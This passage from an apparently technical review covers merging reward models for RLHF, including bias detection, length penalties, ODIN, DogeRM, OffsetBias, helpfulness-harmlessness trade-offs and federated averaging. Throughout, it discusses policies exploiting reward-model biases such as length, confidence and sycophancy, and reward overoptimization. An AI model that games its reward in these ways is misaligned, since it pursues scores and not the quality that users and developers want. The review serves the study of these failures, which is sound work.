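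These checks require a suspected bias to test for. Hahm and colleagues also tried to find the bias without knowing what it was. They sampled 512 answers to each of 200 prompts and tested whether high-scoring and low-scoring answers formed separate clusters in a language model's internal representation. The test flagged 50 prompts for the biased policy and two for an ordinary one, and "can you" was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts. More than half of the flagged prompts were false alarms, so the method is better for suggesting possible biases than for confirming them.

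### Remedies in the data and the loss

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for the unwanted feature from the reward, but this can replace one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on

reward = r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs at each setting. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage.

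With λ = 0, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which shows that the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, while reward models already tend to favor confident answers. They used a single reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging would reduce the problem, but there is no obvious reason it would if all the members favor confidence.

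They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a bias has gone or moved elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The developer has to compare policies trained with and without the correction, measuring quality and several other features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and repeating the comparison with a second starting policy. None of the 30 publications on bias correction that they surveyed reported enough to rule out that the bias had moved. The survey includes Eisenstein and colleagues' work on ensembles, in which shared errors such as a preference for longer summaries persisted.

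Other remedies change what each member learns. Length balancing adjusts the training comparisons so that longer answers no longer win more often. ODIN gives the reward model two output layers, trains one to follow length and the other to ignore it, then discards the first. Iterative retraining collects new comparisons between answers from the optimized policy and trains the reward model again. The results for iterative retraining come from Hahm and colleagues, and the others from the survey by Lamparth and colleagues.

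| Remedy | What it changes | Reported benefit | Cost or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | Data | Correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on one dataset | Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing |
| RRM | Data | Policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5% | Reward model's accuracy on reasoning comparisons fell from 94.6% to 90.6% |
| ODIN | Output layers and loss | Correlation with length fell almost to zero | Another group found no advantage over an ordinary reward model |
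| Iterative retraining | Data | Bias rose much more slowly in the fifth round | Quality also rose more slowly |

RRM only partly worked because it left the dataset biased toward the word "AI". Comparisons with "AI" only in the preferred answer originally outnumbered those with it only in the rejected answer by about 340 to 1, and RRM's extra comparisons reduced the ratio to 2.5 to 1.

In iterative retraining, nearly all of the optimized policy's answers contained "AI" after the first round, so most new comparisons had the word in both answers. In those comparisons, the word adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss. Over five rounds, the share of comparisons with "AI" only in the preferred answer fell from 41.2 to 16.9 percent. But the second and third rounds brought no improvement, and each round required rankings of answers to 2,560 new prompts.

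A developer can combine any of these remedies with weight averaging by applying it to every member before merging. The prompt-reconstruction loss of Lu and colleagues, described earlier, can be applied at the same stage. Training the members on different datasets may also keep them from all learning the same shortcut.

Ramé and colleagues suggest two further options without testing them. One adds a loss term that favors features whose relationship to the label stays the same across several datasets. The other retrains only the last layer, typically on examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label. If the shortcut is length, these could be comparisons in which the shorter answer wins half the time. Last-layer retraining needs relatively little data, and a developer could apply it once to the merged model instead of to each member. It can help only if the earlier layers still represent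 the valid features, including any rare ones that averaging weakened.

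## Merging reward models trained on different data

In the standard method, every model trains on the same comparisons, so averaging mainly cancels differences that arise by chance. Developers also merge models that learned different things, such as a reward model and a math model, or a model that scores helpfulness and one that scores safety. They do this to combine abilities that may each exist in only one of the models.

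Each member's weights are the pretrained weights θ₀ plus a change τᵢ from fine-tuning. A weighted average with coefficients w₁ to w_M, which add up to 1, gives

θ = θ₀ + w₁τ₁ + … + w_Mτ_M

Averaging keeps most of an ability that every member learned in much the same way, but only the fraction wᵢ of the weight change that produced an ability learned by member i alone. Equal coefficients are a sensible default for members that do the same job, but when members are trained on different data, the coefficients determine what the merged model can do.

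Unequal coefficients also cancel less noise. If the members' errors are independent and equally large, averaging their scores with coefficients w₁, …, w_M multiplies the error variance by w₁² + … + w_M². Six equal coefficients give 0.17, but coefficients of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.44, only slightly below the 0.5 from two equal coefficients. Connectivity is also less certain when the members are trained on different data, because the merged model has to work on every member's data and the members were trained toward different goals.

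### Adding math and code to a reward model

Preference comparisons for math or code need expert labelers, whereas anyone can download language models fine-tuned for these subjects. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged such models into a general reward model. All of them started from LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, but their parts don't match exactly, so the method has three rules:

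- **Embeddings** (the vectors that represent tokens): take a weighted average for tokens in both vocabularies. A token that only one model knows keeps that model's vector.
- **Transformer layers:** take λ times the domain model's weights plus 1 − λ times the reward model's.
- **Output layer:** keep the reward model's. The domain model's output layer predicts the next token and has no use here.

The main experiments used λ = 0.35. WARM's argument doesn't cover this kind of merge, because a math model doesn't output a score that an ensemble could average. The method works only if the reward model's output layer can still use the mixed layers' features, and this has to be tested.

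The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent and the share of GSM8K grade-school math problems solved when the reward model picked one of 16 answers from a LLaMA-2 chat model. The merge in the last row used coefficients of 0.2 for each domain model and 0.6 for the reward model.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Code | Math | GSM8K, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 78.9 | 68.2 | 35.3 |
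| With MetaMath | 95.8 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 85.7 | 79.6 | 40.7 |
| With MAmmoTH (math) | 96.1 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 40.5 |
| With a code model | 96.1 | 45.6 | 43.9 | 84.3 | 71.8 | – |
| With MAmmoTH and the code model | – | – | – | 83.0 | 85.2 | 39.5 |

The GSM8K gain of about five points is the strongest evidence, because the test checks final answers and all 16 candidates come from the same model. RewardBench's math comparisons pair reference solutions with wrong solutions by GPT-4, so a reward model could score higher by preferring the style of the reference solutions. This may have happened when Lin, Li and colleagues repeated the merge with models based on Mistral-7B. RewardBench math accuracy rose from 55.0 to 85.0 percent, but the best-of-16 result on GSM8K rose only from 44.2 to 46.6 percent.

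Merging with the code model didn't improve best-of-16 selection on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The score stayed at 17.2 percent. The paper attributes this to the candidates themselves, since even a perfect choice among them would have solved few more problems. The sampling temperature of 0.1 probably contributed, because it makes the 16 candidates very similar. On a third benchmark, Auto-J Eval, both math merges raised math accuracy from 84.4 to 87.5 percent. Those percentages would fit a set of only 32 comparisons, in which case each merged model got just one more right.

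The merges with LLaMA-2 also lowered scores by two to three points on Chat-Hard and by about one point on Safety, where the original reward model was already worse than guessing. Lin, Li and colleagues recommend choosing a λ between 0.2 and 0.5 using a small validation set from the target domain. At λ = 1, the transformer layers retain nothing from preference training. As λ rose, the score gap between correct and incorrect code shrank steadily, while the gap in math first grew and then shrank. A developer should therefore rescale the merged reward before reinforcement learning.

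Fine-tuning the reward model on the small validation set of Auto-J math comparisons worked much less well than merging, raising RewardBench math accuracy only from 68.2 to 68.7 percent. But merging also brings in what the math model learned from its own, far larger dataset. Training the math model on the general preference data would be a stronger baseline, but the paper doesn't try this.

### Judging images with a text reward model

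Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, extended the idea to images. They merged an 8-billion-parameter text reward model with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images. Both contain the same pretrained language model. The merged model keeps the image model's vision components and the reward model's output layer, and combines only the language layers and embeddings.

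A weighted average shrinks both changes, because its coefficients add up to 1. Task arithmetic drops that restriction:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ_vision + τ_reward)

At λ = 0.5 this is the plain average, and at λ = 1 it keeps both changes in full. Two other methods, TIES and DARE, edit the changes before adding them. TIES removes the smallest ones and resolves sign conflicts, while DARE removes a random share and scales up the rest.

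| Method | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA, best of 8 | MMMU-Pro standard, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 48.2% | 29.2% |
| Vision-language model alone | 42.9% | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| Text reward model alone | 38.9% | 42.6% | 29.8% |
| Weighted average | 51.0% | 54.7% | 27.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 57.9% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| TIES | 56.2% | 64.2% | 29.1% |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 59.7% | 58.8% | 30.3% |

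VL-RewardBench consists of comparisons between answers about images, and the other two are question sets. On VL-RewardBench, both original models did worse than guessing, and their weighted average did barely better. Task arithmetic added seven points, and for the language layers it differs from the weighted average only in its coefficients. The best coefficient also varied between benchmarks.

The merged models used the images. Removing the images lowered accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 59.7 to 44.5 percent under DARE with task arithmetic. On the standard MMMU-Pro set, however, removing the images raised accuracy from 30.3 to 32.1 percent, so the small gains there probably come from judging the text.

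As described earlier, Su and colleagues couldn't restore an image reward model's lost visual skills by merging it with its base model. Changing the training data worked better. They mixed ordinary preference data with comparisons between a correct and an incorrect prompt for the same image, where style can't reveal the answer. The resulting reward model improved image generation on GenEval, a test of details such as counts and positions, by an average of 4.0 percent with best-of-N and 5.5 percent with reinforcement learning. For developers who can retrain the reward model, mixing the data is worth trying before merging.

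### Different languages and judging formats

Most evidence on merging across languages comes from judges that write out a verdict instead of returning a single score. *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs* (2024) trained six copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each to judge answers in a different language. Merging the six generally worked better than training one model on all the languages with the same total computing time. The merged judge roughly matched the single-language judges in German and French but did worse than them in languages with little training data.

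A reward model merged from models trained in different languages also has to outperform a single model trained on English comparisons, which may be enough on its own. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that reward models trained on English comparisons scored higher on average in other languages than reward models trained in those languages.

Merging can also combine two ways of judging. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of a model to grade single answers from 1 to 5 and another to pick the better of two answers. They report that merging the two copies produced a better judge than training a single copy on either format or on both together. Of the six merging methods they tried, a version of DARE worked best.

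These successes don't establish a single best method or coefficient. *Merge and Conquer* (2026), which merged new languages into instruction-following models, found no method that was best for every language and model. With task arithmetic, the models quickly collapsed once the coefficient reached about 1.5.

### How OffsetBias used merging

The OffsetBias reward model was made by merging two reward models. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built 8,504 comparisons in which the worse answer contains a serious error but has an appealing style. They wanted to add this data to an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, but expected further fine-tuning to erase some of what it had learned. Instead, they trained an intermediate reward model on the new comparisons and part of FsfairX's original data, then merged it with FsfairX, citing WARM.

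They used SLERP, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. When the angle Ω between the two sets is small, SLERP's coefficients, sin((1 − t)Ω)/sin Ω and sin(tΩ)/sin Ω, are close to 1 − t and t. If both reward models started from the same Llama 3 model, the angle should be small and the result nearly the same as an ordinary weighted average.

Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8 to 89.8 percent. The largest gain was on Chat-Hard, from 65.1 to 80.7 percent, while accuracy on Chat fell from 99.4 to 97.2 percent. On a small test of specific biases, the merged model got 14 of 17 length examples right, up from 7. But it got only 7 of 12 right when the wrong answer repeated familiar knowledge, down from 11.

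Park and colleagues compare the merged model with the original, but not with the intermediate model or one that continued training on the new data. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the new data. Their experiment does show that a developer can use merging to update a reward model, and that fixing one bias can make another worse.

### Choosing coefficients for two objectives

Helpfulness and harmlessness are a hard case for merging because they sometimes require opposite judgments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that preference models trained on only one scored far below chance on the other.

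In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the same kind of data. On a set of hard comparisons from AlpacaEval, the models trained for helpfulness averaged 95.6 percent accuracy, and those trained for harmlessness averaged 15.9 percent. Nearly half of the neurons most active for each objective were shared, and these shared neurons represented the two objectives in incompatible ways. The researchers trained models on both objectives together and didn't merge any, but a merge would have to average the same neurons.

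An example shows how the coefficient trades one objective for the other. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness, h, and another scores safety, s. Each has one layer that detects its own feature and one that weights it, both with strength 1, and ignores the other feature. With a coefficient of λ on the helpfulness model,

weighted sum of scores = λh + (1 − λ)s

score of the merged model = λ²h + (1 − λ)²s

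Answer A is detailed but slightly risky, with h = 3 and s = 1. Answer B is more cautious, with h = 1 and s = 2.

| λ | Weighted sum: A, B | Merged model: A, B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.40, 1.80 | 0.76, 1.32 | B under both |
| 0.4 | 1.80, 1.60 | 0.84, 0.88 | A under the sum, B after merging |
| 0.5 | 2.00, 1.50 | 1.00, 0.75 | A under both |
| 0.8 | 2.60, 1.20 | 1.96, 0.72 | A under both |

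The weighted sum switches from B to A at λ = 0.33 and the merged model at λ = 0.41. Merging also increases the ratio between unequal coefficients, because it squares them.

Real fine-tuned models share most of their weights, so the two methods should differ less. By the earlier Taylor expansion, the weighted sum exceeds the merged score by about

½λ(1 − λ)DᵀHD

where D is the difference between the members' weights and H is the same matrix of second derivatives. The gap widens with distance, and members with different objectives are likely to be further apart than members trained on the same data, so a coefficient that works for the sum may not work for the merge. Merged policies have a similar problem. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) found that a policy merged to match an objective weight of 0.9 fell well short of one trained directly at that weight.

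Separate scores are also easier to control. A developer can put them on the same scale, inspect each one, or change the coefficients during training. *Llama 2* (2023) uses separate reward models for these two objectives because a single model may struggle to do well on both. *Safe RLHF* (2023) tested seven fixed weights for a harmlessness penalty, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights over-optimized one objective, and even the moderate ones did worse than a weight that rose or fell with the policy's measured harmfulness. A merged model needs only one scoring pass, but its single score doesn't show which objective is getting worse.

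### Groups of labelers who disagree

When two groups prefer opposite answers to the same prompt, merging their reward models cancels out their preferences. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 40 users in four groups of ten, which differed in whether they wanted elementary or PhD-level explanations and whether they wanted humor. In each round, a server sent the current reward model to a few users, who trained it on their own comparisons without sharing them. The server then averaged the returned weights. This method, called federated learning, averages repeatedly, so the results may not carry over exactly to a single merge at the end of training.

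After 200 rounds, the averaged model was right on 50.4 percent of comparisons, about the same as guessing, while separate models for the four groups were right on 92.2 percent on average. Training one model on everyone's pooled data did no better than averaging, at 50.5 percent. A weighted sum of the groups' scores would have the same problem, because when two groups prefer opposite answers, any fixed ranking of those answers must be wrong for one group.

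The averaged model was still a good starting point. After ten training steps on a user's own comparisons, its accuracy reached 93.5 percent. Kim, Cho and colleagues suggest that averaging preserved the ability to tell the two styles apart, which all users needed, and canceled only the preference between them.

When groups differ in size, the average favors the larger ones. With group sizes of 15, 15, 5 and 5, the two groups that wanted elementary explanations had three quarters of the weight. Accuracy ranged from 98 percent for one of these groups to about 10 percent for one of the small ones, and ten steps of personal training barely changed the overall accuracy of 61.8 percent. Sampling users evenly from the groups raised accuracy after those ten steps to 92.4 percent. Longer training also helped, as 400 rounds of ordinary averaging followed by the same ten steps reached 90.6 percent.

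When the groups are unknown, the paper proposes a method that first finds them by clustering. It then averages users within each group in proportion to their data and weights all groups equally. If two groups had 15 and 5 labelers and every labeler contributed the same amount of data, a one-time merge would use coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.75 and 0.25. Whether that is fairer depends on whether the reward model should represent groups or individuals.

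Real labelers disagree less than these simulated ones. On summaries judged by 34 people, federated averaging with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 71.3 percent accuracy before any personalization, compared with 64.7 percent for a model trained on the pooled data. The test had about 1,700 comparisons, so the difference is too large to come from the choice of comparisons, but each method ran only once.

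Other methods keep the groups' scores separate and combine them during reinforcement learning. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives a larger coefficient to groups whose preferences the policy has served poorly so far. *APPA* (2026) also adapts how it combines the groups' rewards. With a merged reward model, each change in the coefficients would require a new merge and new tests.

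### Benchmark accuracy and overoptimization

None of these merges has been shown to reduce overoptimization. Neither Lin, Li and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning. Both groups say this was because it is sensitive to its settings and they had limited computing resources. Their best-of-N tests used 16 and 8 answers, which correspond to KL divergences of only 1.84 and 1.20. Park and colleagues tested their merged reward model on fixed comparisons. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but with the reward model trained on mixed data.

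The benefits found for WARM may not carry over to DogeRM. A DogeRM merge contains only one reward model, so if that model overrates long or confident answers, no other reward model can offset the error. Merging could also weaken the features that limited this error. But a reward model that recognizes faulty arithmetic should be less likely to overrate a confident wrong solution, and this benefit could be larger or smaller than the harm.

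Math suits the missing experiment because a program can check the final answers, so no second reward model is needed to judge them. A developer would match the score scales of the original and merged reward models, then train a policy against each until the share of correct answers falls. If merging only raises the starting accuracy, both policies should begin to decline at about the same KL divergence. If it also reduces overoptimization, the policy trained against the merged model should keep improving for longer.
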